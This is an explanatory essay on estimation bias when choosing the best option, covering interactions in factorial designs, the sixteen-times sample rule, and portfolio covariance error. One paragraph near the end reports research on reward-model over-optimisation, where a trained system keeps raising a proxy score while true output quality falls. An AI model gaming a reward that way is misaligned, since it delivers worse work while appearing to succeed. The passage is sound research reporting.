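Near ties are common among bundles, because two bundles that differ only in a weak feature have almost the same value. Suppose that two of the city's components are so valuable that it always includes them, and the other three do nothing. Eight programmes then tie for first place. Even though the city knows which components matter most, it still overestimates its chosen programme on average. The expected disappointment is 0.13 in the additive model, from three main-effect errors, and 0.45 in the saturated model, from the highest of eight independent errors.

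More data does not increase the average bias of the top estimate, as Lam and Qian note, but it may reduce the bias slowly even in some continuous problems. How large a sample must be before it reliably identifies the best option depends on the problem. Kleywegt and Shapiro give an example with three options, restated here as gains:

- The safe option always pays 0.
- The tempting option usually pays 1 but occasionally loses 2,000.
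- The lottery option usually loses 2 but occasionally pays 1,000.

The rare outcome has a probability of 1 in 1,001 and affects the tempting option and the lottery option together. Both are worth about −1 on average, so the safe option is best. The tempting option looks best in any sample without the rare outcome, and the lottery option looks best in a sample of up to 500 observations that includes it. Any sample of up to 500 observations therefore leads to the wrong choice, even though there are only three options.

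### Combinations that few people have tried

In a balanced design, every bundle has an error variance of p s²/N. In an unbalanced design, p s²/N is still the average error variance over the observations if the noise variance is constant, but rarely observed bundles have much larger errors than common ones.

Interaction terms make this imbalance worse. Suppose the city tests only coaching and childcare and collects 320 ratings, but just eight of them are for coaching without childcare. The other three bundles have 104 ratings each. Least squares gives these standard errors for the estimated values:

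| Bundle | Ratings | Additive model | With the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching only | 8 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Each of the other three | 104 | 0.095 | 0.098 |

The additive model assumes that coaching adds the same amount with or without childcare, so it can estimate the value of coaching alone mostly from the 312 other ratings. The interaction term removes that assumption, so the estimate then depends on the eight ratings of coaching alone. The term makes almost no difference for the other three bundles, and nearly all the extra noise is in the estimate for coaching alone, the rare bundle.

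A search for the highest estimate tends to pick options like this one. In the earlier example with five components, a saturated model and equal true values, suppose the 320 ratings are split unevenly, with 19 for each of 16 programmes and one for each of the other 16. The errors then have a standard deviation of 0.23 for the common programmes and 1 for the rare ones. The highest estimate belongs to a rare programme more than 99% of the time, and expected disappointment is 1.77, compared with 0.65 in the balanced experiment, which has the same number of ratings, programmes and coefficients.

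Sparse data can cause disappointment even with little noise if the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model is accurate on historical data from randomly assigned treatments. The treatment with the highest predicted outcome lies where there are few data, and its true outcome is zero, so the entire predicted benefit is error. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that ordinary linear regression with many variables produces similar errors where data are sparse.

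## How much data does an interaction estimate need, and how large are real interactions?

With +1/−1 coding, an interaction term adds as much noise to a value model as a main effect does. But real interactions are usually smaller than main effects, so it takes more data to tell them from noise, sixteen times as much by a common rule of thumb.

### The sixteen-times rule

The statistician Andrew Gelman set out the rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). He had in mind a medical trial with equal numbers of men and women, but the same reasoning works for coaching and childcare:

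- The main effect of coaching, measured as a difference, is the average rating with coaching minus the average without it. Each average comes from N/2 ratings and has a variance of 2s²/N. The difference therefore has a variance of 4s²/N and a standard error of 2s/√N.
- The interaction is the gain from coaching with childcare minus the gain without it. It combines four averages, each from N/4 ratings and with a variance of 4s²/N. The variances add up to 16s²/N, so the standard error is 4s/√N.
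- Gelman assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. With half the size and twice the standard error, it is four times smaller relative to its noise. Standard errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so making up a factor of four takes 4² = 16 times as many ratings.

With the city's 320 ratings, the standard error is 0.11 for the gain from coaching and 0.22 for the interaction. If the true gain is 0.31, or 2.8 standard errors, the city has an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant estimate, meaning one at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. An interaction half that size is 0.7 standard errors, so the chance falls to 10%. The city would need 5,120 ratings to raise it to 80%.

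When such a weak interaction reaches significance, its estimate averages 2.4 standard errors, more than three times the true value. Looking only at significant results is a form of selection, so it inflates estimates much as picking the top programme does. In Kimber and colleagues' smoking trial, the estimate for the one significant pair out of ten is probably too high for this reason.

### When the factor is four or one

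Gelman's 2023 follow-up, also called *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, varies the size of the interaction while keeping the average gain at 20. The last column below converts his examples to +1/−1 coding.

| Gain in one group | Gain in the other | Interaction | Data needed, relative to the main effect | β₁₂ ÷ β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 10 | 16 times | 1/4 |
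| 10 | 30 | 20 | 4 times | 1/2 |
| 0 | 40 | 40 | the same | 1 |

The rule also holds under +1/−1 coding, where the main effect and the interaction have equal standard errors. That coding divides the main effect and its standard error by 2, and the interaction and its standard error by 4. An interaction half as large as the main effect then has a coefficient a quarter as large as the main effect's, so detecting it still takes sixteen times the data.

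Gelman checked this by simulating 1,000 observations with s = 10. When he measured effects as differences, the standard errors were 0.63 for the main effects and 1.26 for the interaction. With +1/−1 coding, they were all 0.31. With 0/1 coding, the interaction's standard error was again 1.26, but the main effects' were 0.89 because each main-effect coefficient is then estimated from only half the data.

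In the running example, coaching adds 1 without childcare and 3 with it. This is the same ratio as in the middle row of the table, so estimating the interaction takes four times as much data as estimating the main effect. In Rocke's pilot plant, where the temperature effect was 13 with one catalyst and 33 with the other, it takes about five times as much.

Gelman considers half the main effect a useful starting point for the size of an interaction when an effect varies between groups but stays fairly stable. When a reader asked what he based this on, he replied that it depends on the application. The required sample grows quickly as the interaction shrinks. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives sample sizes for a trial with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 participants, and detecting one of 0.15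 takes 10,624. An interaction twice the size of the main effect needs the same sample as the main effect. Detecting the smaller interaction therefore takes 16 times as many participants as detecting the main effect, which matches Gelman's factor.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, calculates how many participants a study needs to test whether a new condition changes an effect already found in a single setting. If the original study had 100 participants and the new condition removes 70% of the effect, the interaction study needs 800.

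Some participants may also not use what a programme offers. If 80% take up coaching and 80% take up childcare, independently of each other, only 64% get both. The measured gain from coaching alone then shrinks to 80% of its full size, and the measured surplus to 64%. A commenter on Gelman's follow-up argues that even a factor of 16 is too optimistic because of problems like this.

### Fewer ratings for each combination

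A group of k features has 2ᵏ combinations of "in" and "out", so N ratings give only N/2ᵏ ratings per combination. A term of order k, measured as a difference, has a standard error of 2ᵏs/√N. The table shows what this means for ten components and 1,000 ratings, with s = 1 and a design as balanced as possible.

| Order (k) | Number of terms | Ratings per combination | Standard error of the difference |
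|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 500 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 45 | 250 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 120 | 125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 210 | about 62 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 252 | about 31 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1 | just under 1 | none |

With 1,000 ratings, at least 24 of the 1,024 programmes get no rating. Least squares then has no unique solution for the saturated model, so the tenth-order term has no standard error.

If interactions kept halving in size, each additional order would multiply the required sample by 16. A three-way interaction would need 256 times as much data as a main effect, and a four-way interaction 4,096 times.

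### How much main effects and pairs explain

Researchers often judge the importance of interactions by the share of the variance in true values across bundles that the interactions explain. With +1/−1 coding, this variance is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the intercept. For coaching and childcare, it is 1² + 1² + 0.5² = 2.25. The main effects contribute 2 of this, or 89%.

In *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024) calculated such shares for 20 protein data sets. The features are the amino acids at 3 to 16 sites, and the value is a measured property such as how strongly an antibody binds to a virus. The number of possible variants ranges from 32 to 160,000, and each data set covers at least 40% of them. Park and colleagues fitted models with main effects, then pairs, then triples, and tested each model on variants left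 out of the fit.

Main effects alone explained a median of 91% of the variance. Main effects and pairwise interactions together explained a median of 96%, and at least 92% in every data set. Adding three-way interactions raised the share by a median of 2 percentage points and never by more than 4. In all but one data set, between 6 and 44 terms were enough to predict the measurements with 90% accuracy. In the exception, the experimenters had deliberately chosen sites rich in interactions.

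These shares depend on an S-shaped curve that Park and colleagues applied to the sum of the terms to account for the upper and lower limits of what an experiment can measure. Without the curve, the median shares fall to 59% for main effects and 87% with pairs. In one antibody data set, 99.9% of the variants were at the bottom of the measurable range, and the curve raised the share explained by main effects from 1% to 97%.

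Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), who had helped produce some of the data, replied to an early version of the paper in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They objected to the curve because many of the data sets measure binding energy, and they would expect the effects of mutations on binding energy to add up without one. A variant may also fail to bind because it lacks one of several mutations that work only in combination, and the curve would then hide a real interaction.

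Each side supported its view with simulations. Park and colleagues simulated data containing only three-way interactions and a curve, and their models with main effects and pairwise interactions correctly explained none of the variance. Dupic and colleagues simulated main effects and four pairwise interactions without a curve, but an additive model fitted to these data made it look as if there was one.

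Dupic and colleagues also argue that even strong interactions may explain little of the variance. In their simplest example, two mutations are worth 1 together and nothing otherwise. With +1/−1 coding, the two main effects and the interaction all have coefficients of 1/4, so main effects explain two-thirds of the variance even though neither mutation does anything alone. If the value required three mutations, main effects and pairwise interactions would together still explain 86%.

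There is direct evidence of higher-order interactions too. For one antibody with 16 variable sites, Dupic and colleagues found that a model with interactions up to the fifth order best predicted variants left out of the fit. Faure and colleagues' work on protein stability, summarized in AZoLifeSciences' *Study Reveals Simplified Rules for Predicting Protein Behavior* (2024), did not capture interactions among three or more mutations, which could matter a lot in some proteins.

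The share of variance explained averages over all bundles, but someone looking for the best bundle cares about a few at the top. In Park and colleagues' data sets, the pairs model's predictions were off by more than a fifth of the measurable range for up to 2% of the variants, because of either higher-order interactions or measurement errors. Two percent of 1,024 programmes is about 20, and the best could be among them.

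### Hierarchy, sparsity and heredity

Statisticians who design experiments expect that interactions will usually be smaller than main effects and will get smaller as their order rises (hierarchy). They also expect that only a few of the possible effects will matter (sparsity), and that interactions will tend to involve features that also have main effects (heredity).

In a 2006 MIT doctoral thesis, *System regularities in design of experiments and their applications*, Li studied all three in 113 data sets from published factorial experiments. Li also found that most of the active two-way interactions, those large enough to count as real, were synergistic. A synergistic interaction raises the outcome further when both features are set to raise it, but also raises it when both are set to lower it. The interaction between coaching and childcare is synergistic because it adds 0.5 both to the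 value of the full pair and to the value of having neither. Where synergy is common, a noise-free additive model would tend to undervalue the programme it ranks highest.

How sparse effects appear depends partly on the size of the experiment. JMP, a maker of statistical software, notes that many and possibly most effects become statistically significant if the experiment is large enough, so a small experiment may find few effects because it misses the weak ones. Published studies can also report too many effects. Data Colada suspects that many of the interactions psychologists report come from searching the data until something turns up significant.

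JMP's *Principles and Guidelines for Experimental Design* defines two versions of heredity as rules for building models. Under strong heredity, a model may include a pairwise interaction only if it includes both main effects, while weak heredity requires only one. *The Kernel Interaction Trick* (Agrawal, Trippe and colleagues, 2019) calls the strong version "strong hierarchy" and describes it as a common assumption that makes estimation easier when a model has very many pairs.

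Heredity fails when a component helps in one setting and does equal harm in another, because its main effect is then zero while its interaction is large. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists, includes such reversals among its 12 types of interaction, though it describes interactions as often modest in size. The smoking trial may contain another exception to heredity, since neither flavour advice nor text messages had a detectable main effect.

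Whether heredity holds also depends on the coding. The two mutations that work only together satisfy it with +1/−1 coding, where each has a main effect of 1/4, but violate it with 0/1 coding, where they have an interaction of 1 and no main effects.

### Human value judgments

There is much less evidence about how people value combinations. Hierarchy and sparsity seem plausible when components serve fairly separate purposes, as a travel pass and a training course might, but less plausible when people regard a component as unacceptable or essential.

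Suppose the city's raters give the lowest score to every programme with a cash grant, whatever else it offers. Each of the other components then adds value only in programmes without the grant, as in the last row of Gelman's table. If those components don't interact with each other, each one's interaction with the grant is as large as its main effect.

If a programme is worthless unless it includes all five components, the 31 coefficients other than the intercept are all the same size under +1/−1 coding. Main effects explain only 5/31 of the variance, or 16%, and adding pairwise interactions brings the total to 48%. Heredity still holds, but hierarchy and sparsity do not.

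Rating scales can also distort interactions. If the city's scale stopped at 7, raters could not give coaching and childcare together their true value of 8, and the measured surplus would fall from 2 to 1. If the true values were additive, the same ceiling could make the measured interaction negative. A curve like Park and colleagues' might correct for this, but the ratings alone may not be enough to tell whether the scale was too short or the raters saw little extra value in the combination.

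## Does the measured gap follow the number of parameters?

Portfolio choice is the best-studied test of whether more parameters lead to more disappointment. An investor who wants a low-risk portfolio has to estimate how every pair of assets moves together, so the number of estimated parameters grows roughly with the square of the number of assets. The gap between estimated and actual risk usually widens as the investor adds assets, but it depends mainly on the ratio of adjustable portfolio weights to periods of data, not on the number of parameters.

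### The minimum-variance portfolio

An asset's return is its percentage change in value over a period, such as a day. The variance of the return is a common measure of risk, and the covariance of two assets measures how much their returns move together. If an investor puts a share wᵢ of the money into each asset i, the variance of the portfolio's return is

variance = Σ wᵢwⱼσᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all i and j, σᵢⱼ is the covariance of assets i and j, and σᵢᵢ is the variance of asset i. This has the same form as a value model with pairwise terms, except that the features are shares of money instead of yes/no components, and lower values are better.

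The minimum-variance portfolio is the set of weights that adds up to 1 and makes the portfolio's variance as small as possible. For two uncorrelated assets with variances of 1 and 4, it puts 80% of the money into the first and 20% into the second, for a variance of 0.8. Weights can be negative if the investor can sell short, which means borrowing an asset and selling it.

With d assets there are d(d+1)/2 variances and covariances. The investor estimates them from T past periods and then minimises the estimated variance. Three quantities matter:

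- The optimum is the variance of the best portfolio, which the investor could find only by knowing the true covariances.
- The claimed variance is the estimated variance of the portfolio that the investor chooses.
- The realised variance is the true variance of that same portfolio.

The claimed variance is below the optimum on average, for the same reason that a top estimate is too high. The realised variance can't be below the optimum. If d and T are both large and returns are independent from one period to the next, then

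claimed ≈ (1 − d/T) × optimum

realised ≈ optimum ÷ (1 − d/T)

Bouchaud and Potters (2009), in *Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory*, give both results for standard deviations and say they hold whatever the true correlations are. *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016) gives the combined result for variances, with the claimed variance equal to (1 − d/T)² times the realised variance. The table shows the variances as multiples of the optimum.

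| d/T | Claimed | Realised | Realised ÷ claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 |

With half as many assets as periods, the portfolio's realised variance is four times its estimated variance. The difference between the two, the disappointment, is 1.5 times the variance of the optimal portfolio. Of this, 0.5 comes from underestimating the optimal variance and 1 is regret, because the optimal portfolio has half the realised variance.

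Ratios like these are realistic. Bouchaud and Potters describe 500 stocks and 2,500 days of data as typical, so d/T is 0.2. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2007) say in *Divergent estimation error in portfolio optimization and in linear regression* that banks may hold several hundred assets but never use more than about 1,000 periods of data.

*Noisy Covariance Matrices and Portfolio Optimization II* compares the theory with real returns on 406 assets over 654 periods. The realised standard deviation was about 3 times the estimated one, whereas the theory predicts 2.6 times. In variances, the factors are about 9 and 7. Extreme returns may explain some of the difference, since Bouchaud and Potters note that the underestimate is worse when large returns are more common than under a normal distribution.

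### Why the number of covariances matters so little

An investor with 50 assets and 100 days of data estimates 1,275 variances and covariances. An investor with 500 assets and 1,000 days of data estimates 125,250. In both cases, the realised variance is about four times the claimed variance.

The errors in all those covariances have little effect on the estimated variance of a portfolio if the investor chooses the weights without looking at the data. Bouchaud and Potters point out that this estimate is unbiased, with a relative mean squared error of about 1/T. For 500 assets held in equal amounts, 1,000 days of normally distributed returns give the portfolio's variance to within about 4.5%, although the investor has estimated 125,250 parameters.

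Minimising the variance does harm because it fits the weights to the errors. There are only d − 1 weights to fit, since they must add up to 1. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits note that the problem is equivalent to a linear regression, which makes the effect of each weight easy to see:

- Start with all the money in asset 1, and then move a share wⱼ into each other asset j. The portfolio's return is r₁ − Σ wⱼ(r₁ − rⱼ), where r₁ and rⱼ are the returns of the two assets.
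- Choosing the shares that minimise the variance of this return is a least-squares regression of r₁ on the d − 1 differences r₁ − rⱼ.
- In a regression, each fitted coefficient removes on average 1/T of the variance that would remain with the true coefficients. The claimed variance is therefore about 1 − (d − 1)/T times the optimum.

*High-dimensionality effects in the Markowitz problem and other quadratic programs* (2012) proves a more general version for normally distributed returns. If the weights must satisfy k linear constraints, the claimed variance is too low by a factor of 1 − (d − k)/(T − 1). Each constraint leaves the investor one fewer weight to fit to noise but doesn't change the number of covariances.

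When d is small compared with T, the gap between claimed and realised variance is about 2d/T times the optimum. The disappointment in the staffing example had the same form, with staffing levels in place of assets. As d approaches T, the gap grows much faster.

The faster growth comes from combinations of assets that look almost free of risk by chance. Some combinations really are safe. Bouchaud and Potters give the example of buying Coca-Cola shares and selling Pepsi shares, which should hardly gain or lose anything if the two stocks move closely together. But suppose all assets are independent with a variance of 1, so that all combinations of the same size, measured by the sum of squared weights, are equally risky. When d/T is 0.5, the estimated variance of combinations of size 1 still ranges from 0.09 to 2.9. The minimum-variance portfolio gives much more weight to those with low estimates.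 As d/T approaches 1, the lowest estimated variance falls to zero and the portfolio's realised variance grows without limit.

### When every coefficient changes the portfolio

The number of parameters matters more when an investor acts on every coefficient separately. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan, 2025) studies strategies that use p signals, such as past price changes, to forecast the returns of m assets. A regression estimates pm coefficients, one for each pair of signal and asset, and the investor buys more of the assets with high forecasts.

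If the covariances are known, the average profit in the data used for fitting overstates the future average by exactly pm/T, in the model's units. Errors in the coefficients don't change the average future profit, but they make future profits more variable. That lowers the Sharpe ratio, the average return (usually in excess of a safe interest rate) divided by the standard deviation of returns.

Jacquier and colleagues measure the share of the original Sharpe ratio that remains on new data. In a simulation based on commodity futures, a strategy fitted to ten years of data keeps only 30%. Estimating one set of coefficients for all assets raises this to 71%. (One passage of the paper gives the two percentages in the opposite order, but its introduction confirms the 30%.) The pooled model may be slightly wrong, because assets may respond differently to the same signal, but it is still worth using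 if it avoids enough noise.

Paulsen and Söhl give a simple correction for strategies whose average returns are estimated while the covariances are known. If S is the annualised Sharpe ratio after fitting k parameters to T years of data, then

estimated future Sharpe ratio = S − k/(TS)

With ten years of data, five parameters reduce a ratio of 1 to 0.5, and ten reduce it to zero. Reducing a ratio of 2 to zero over the same period takes 40 parameters, because the number required is TS², where T is the number of years and S is the starting ratio.

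They also write that 18 parameters are enough to reduce the average realised Sharpe ratio to zero when the true best ratio is 3 and there is one year of data. This would be striking, because a ratio of 3 is very high, but it relies on an approximation for long samples. Calculating directly from their set-up gives an average claimed ratio of about 5.2 and an average realised ratio of about 1.7. With 18 parameters, the investor therefore still gets about a third of the claimed ratio and a little more than half of what was possible.

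These results treat the covariances as known. Jacquier and colleagues used simulations to find out how much difference it makes to estimate them as well:

- With 20 assets, which have 210 variances and covariances, the results with estimated and true covariances were nearly identical.
- With 500 assets and fewer than 500 periods, the claimed Sharpe ratio was higher with estimated covariances, and the realised ratio was almost zero.
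- With 500 assets and more than 500 periods, the strategy with estimated covariances did slightly better on new data than the one with the true covariances.

The last result can happen because the true covariances are guaranteed to be the best choice only if the forecasts are also exact. Together, the three results show that 125,250 extra parameters can ruin a strategy or do no harm, depending on the amount of data.

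A larger gap also doesn't necessarily mean a worse portfolio. In another of their examples, a single signal works equally well for every asset. If the assets have an average correlation of 1%, each added asset lowers the share of the Sharpe ratio that is realised. But the realised ratio rises at first, because spreading money over more assets reduces risk by more than the extra estimation error increases it. With a correlation of 10%, the extra estimation error outweighs the benefit of spreading the money.

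### Three- and four-way co-moments

Variance does not distinguish well between frequent moderate losses and rare severe ones, so some investors also look at a portfolio's kurtosis, which is high when extreme returns are common. Kurtosis depends on the fourth-order co-moment of every group of four assets, which is the average product of their returns, measured from their means. Third-order co-moments are the same averages for groups of three. Co-moments enter the formulas for a portfolio the way third- and fourth-order interaction terms enter a value model, with the portfolio weights as features.

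An asset can appear more than once in a group, so d assets have d(d+1)(d+2)(d+3)/24 distinct fourth-order co-moments. The numbers grow quickly:

| Assets | Pairwise | Three-way | Four-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 35 | 70 |
| 50 | 1,275 | 22,100 | 292,825 |

In *Nonlinear Shrinkage for Higher Moments Estimation in Large Portfolios*, Ruelloux, Bongiorno and Challet (2026) estimated fourth-order co-moments from 100 days of US stock returns and compared them with the co-moments from a later 100-day window. They divided the squared error by the squared size of the later values, so predicting zero for every co-moment scores exactly 1.

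With 5 stocks, the ordinary estimates had an error of 1.37, already worse than predicting zero. With 50 stocks, the error was 3.05, little more than double, although the number of co-moments grew more than 4,000-fold. Estimates of pairwise correlations between the same 50 stocks had an error of 0.33, so the fourth-order estimates were far noisier.

Ruelloux and colleagues then found that removing most of the parameters reduced the error far less than changing how they estimated the rest. They first rewrote the co-moments in terms of combinations of stocks that capture the main joint movements, which let them set all but 1,275 of the 292,825 distinct coefficients to zero. The error fell only from 3.05 to 2.96. They then replaced the values of those 1,275 coefficients with averages from thousands of earlier pairs of windows, and the error fell to 0.78.

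More data did not help the ordinary estimates either. Their error rose from 3.05 to 8.16 when the estimation window grew from 100 to 500 days. A longer window is more likely to include a crash such as the one in March 2020, and a single crash can dominate an average of fourth powers. The formulas for the minimum-variance portfolio rely on every period being equally representative of the future, which was not the case here.

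Large errors in the co-moments again mattered less for portfolios with random weights. The ordinary estimates of those portfolios' kurtosis had a relative squared error of 0.34. But when Ruelloux and colleagues chose weights to reduce both the variance and the fourth moment, portfolios based on the recalibrated estimates had lower realised volatility and kurtosis than those based on the ordinary ones in all 12 settings they tried with 100 days of data.

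### Other estimators and restrictions

Shrinkage can reduce the gap without removing any covariances from the model. A covariance shrinkage estimator is a weighted average of the estimated covariance matrix and a simpler target, such as a matrix with equal variances and no correlations. Paulsen and Söhl cite Ledoit and Wolf, who derived how much to shrink for the best realised Sharpe ratio when the average returns are known.

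Suppose the assets are independent with equal variances, d/T is 0.5, and the investor gives the estimates and the target equal weight. For large d and T, the claimed variance is then 0.89 times the optimum and the realised variance is 1.11 times the optimum. The realised variance is 1.2 times the claimed one, compared with four times without shrinkage, even though the investor estimates the same number of covariances from the same data in both cases. The example favours shrinkage because its target is correct, whereas real assets are correlated.

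In *Performance analysis and optimal selection of large mean-variance portfolios under estimation risk*, Rubio, Mestre and Palomar (2011) analyse shrinkage estimators in more realistic cases. They find that the size of the underestimate still depends on d/T, the ratio of assets to observations, but also on the true behaviour of the returns. No single formula in d/T applies to every shrinkage estimator.

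Restricting the available portfolios also changes the gap. Kondor and Varga-Haszonits explain that a ban on short selling stops the realised variance from growing without limit as d approaches T, because the investor can't hold huge positive and negative positions that seem to cancel each other's risk. The choice is still unreliable, because more and more weights end up at zero and the assets that drop out change almost at random from one sample to the next.

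### More parameters than observations

When there are more assets than periods, many portfolios have an estimated variance of exactly zero, so the investor needs another rule to choose among them. The minimum-norm rule picks the portfolio with the smallest sum of squared weights, which avoids extreme positions.

Its effect is easy to calculate for independent assets with equal variances, where the best portfolio holds equal amounts of each:

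- The T periods of data rule out T of the d possible directions in which the weights can point, because a portfolio with any component in those directions has a positive estimated variance.
- The minimum-norm rule takes the equal-weight portfolio, removes its components in the excluded directions, and rescales the rest so that the weights add up to 1.
- The removed components account on average for a fraction T/d of the sum of squared weights. After rescaling, the sum is about 1/(d − T), compared with 1/d for the best portfolio.

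The realised variance is therefore about 1/(1 − T/d) times the optimum, which is the formula for fewer assets than periods with T and d swapped. The next table gives the variances for 100 periods, each as a percentage of the variance of a single asset.

| Assets | Variances and covariances | Optimum | Claimed | Realised | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 9 | 11.1 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 1,275 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
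| 80 | 3,240 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 6.25 | 6 |
| 125 | 7,875 | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 200 | 20,100 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 400 | 80,200 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The gap widens until the number of assets reaches the number of periods, then narrows while the parameter count keeps growing. The claimed variance is still useless above 100 assets because it is always zero, but the realised variance is far lower with 400 assets than with 50.

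Statisticians call this pattern double descent, because a model's error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Lu, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *"Double Descent" in Portfolio Optimization*, looked for it in US stock returns. They built assets by grouping the 1,500 largest stocks by various characteristics, fitted portfolios of 2 to 700 of these assets to 120 months of data, and measured the portfolios' Sharpe ratios on later returns.

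With fewer than 120 assets, the best result was a Sharpe ratio of about 0.8, from 39 assets. With more than 450, it was about 1.4. Lu and colleagues estimate that an investor who knew the true averages and covariances could reach 1.42 with 121 assets and never more than 1.44 with any number. By that estimate, diversification beyond 121 assets could add almost nothing, and they attribute most of the improvement beyond that size to better estimation. But they calibrated the estimate to the same performance curve, so it is not independent evidence. They also chose the best sizes by their results on the later returns, which probably makes both top Sharpe ratios a little too high.

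The second improvement isn't guaranteed. Lu and colleagues find that it depends on how strongly common factors drive the assets' returns. They also find that the minimum-norm rule helps partly because it brings portfolios closer to equal weights, which tend to do well in practice. In simulations by Jacquier and colleagues with 500 assets and fewer than 500 periods, the realised Sharpe ratio was close to zero despite a form of shrinkage. The two studies use different estimators, forecasts and assets, and any of these differences could explain the contrast.

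A larger model can also be safer to optimise against in machine learning. AI developers often train a reward model to predict which outputs people prefer, then train their system to score highly on it. If they optimise too far, the score keeps rising while the quality of the outputs falls, which is called over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of human judges to measure the "true" score of every output. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. When the amount of training data was the same, optimising against the larger of these models led to higher true scores and less over-optimisation.

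The experiment shows that a higher parameter count does not always widen the gap, but its models were small by current standards. The judge may also have been easier for the larger reward models to copy because it was a similar kind of model, and human preferences may be harder to learn.

The parameter count therefore predicts the gap only when the estimator, the amount of data and the set of options stay the same. The city's comparison of its additive and saturated models kept all three the same and changed only the terms in the model. If the city had 20 components instead of five, a model with triples would have more coefficients than the city has ratings, and many sets of coefficients would fit the data equally well. The disappointment would then depend on the rule the city used to choose among them.

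## Does leaving the interactions out avoid the problem?

Leaving the interactions out removes the noise that comes from estimating them. But if the interactions are real, it also introduces an error that more data cannot reduce. A simpler model therefore predicts better only when the omitted interactions are small compared with the noise in their estimates.

A model is misspecified if no choice of coefficients can reproduce the true values. An additive model is misspecified whenever a real interaction exists.

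### Components that work only together

Suppose coaching and childcare together produce a benefit of 6 points, but either one alone produces none. Coaching costs the equivalent of 4 points and childcare 1 point. The table shows each programme's value after costs and the value predicted by an additive model fitted to unlimited data from a balanced experiment.

| Programme | True value | Additive prediction |
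|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1.5 |
| Coaching only | −4 | −2.5 |
| Childcare only | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | −0.5 |

The best programme offers both components, but the city would choose childcare alone if it used the additive model. It would expect a gain of 0.5 but lose 1, so offering nothing would have been better. The model assigns half of the joint benefit, or 3 points, to each component. This is less than coaching costs but more than childcare costs, so the city would leave out coaching and keep childcare. More ratings would only bring the estimates closer to these wrong predictions.

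Without the costs, the additive model would value the pair at 4.5 instead of 6 but still correctly rank it first. Omitting an interaction distorts the predicted values but doesn't necessarily change the choice.

Components can also reduce each other's value. Jerzak, Chandra and Hazra (2025), in *MiniMax Learning of Interpretable Factored Stochastic Policies from Conjoint Data*, give an example from surveys in which people choose between political candidates with randomly assigned features. Voters like outsiders and moderates, but they think outsider moderates lack credibility. With +1/−1 coding, main effects of 5 and 3 percentage points and an interaction of −6 put an outsider moderate 2 points above the average candidate. An additive model predicts 8 points for the outsider moderate, but the outsider hardliner is actually the candidate 8 points above average.

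### When a real interaction is better left out

In a balanced design with +1/−1 coding, omitting an interaction with a true coefficient of β shifts every bundle's predicted value up or down by β. This adds β² to the mean squared error. Estimating the interaction instead adds its sampling variance, s²/N. Including the term therefore improves the predictions on average if

β² > s²/N

or, equivalently, if the true coefficient is larger than its standard error. The interaction between coaching and childcare easily qualifies, at 0.5 against a standard error of 0.056.

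Now suppose all 26 interactions among the five components are real and equal in size, with some positive and others negative. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the predictions.

| Size of each interaction | Additive model | Saturated model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| 0.056 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

When the interactions are 0.03, the additive model is wrong about every one of them and still predicts better than the saturated model.

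Leaving the interactions out can also lead to better choices. Suppose the city has already decided to offer coaching and is considering childcare, which has a main effect of 0.1. The only interaction is between the two, and it is either 0.03 or −0.03, so childcare is worth adding either way. With normally distributed noise, the city makes the right choice 96% of the time if it uses the additive model. If it also estimates the interaction, it makes the right choice 95% of the time when the interaction is 0.03 and only 81% of the time when it is −0.03.

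Hagerty and Srinivasan (1991), in *Comparing the Predictive Powers of Alternative Multiple Regression Models*, derive a more general condition. A correct model with t coefficients predicts better than a simpler one with m coefficients if

Pₜ² − Pₘ² > (1 − Pₜ²)(t − m)/n

Here n is the number of observations, and P² is the share of the observations' variance that a model would explain if its best coefficients were known exactly. The left side is the squared bias that simplifying adds, and the right side is the variance it removes. For a single extra term in a balanced design, the inequality reduces to β² > s²/N.

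The city has only an estimate of β, and the square of that estimate exceeds β² by s²/N on average. Hagerty and Srinivasan recommend a rule that allows for this. For a single term, the rule amounts to including the term if its estimate is more than about 1.4 standard errors from zero, a lower threshold than the usual 1.96 for statistical significance.

Even this rule involves selection if the city applies it to many terms. If all 26 interactions are really zero, about four will pass on average, and they will be the ones with the largest errors.

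### A good fit and a worthless recommendation

These conditions concern the average error over all bundles, but the city acts on the highest estimate. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin use an artificial example in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* to show how much the average error can differ from the error in the highest estimate. The example has a single feature, which can take any value in a range, and the model is a straight line.

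Suppose the city can give participants anywhere from 0 to 20 hours of coaching a week. The value rises steadily from 0 to a peak of 10 points, then falls steadily back to 0 at 20 hours, perhaps because full-time participants lose a benefit. The city randomly assigns an unlimited number of people evenly across this range, measures their results exactly, and fits a straight line through zero.

Let t be the hours as a fraction of 20, and let t₀ be the position of the peak.

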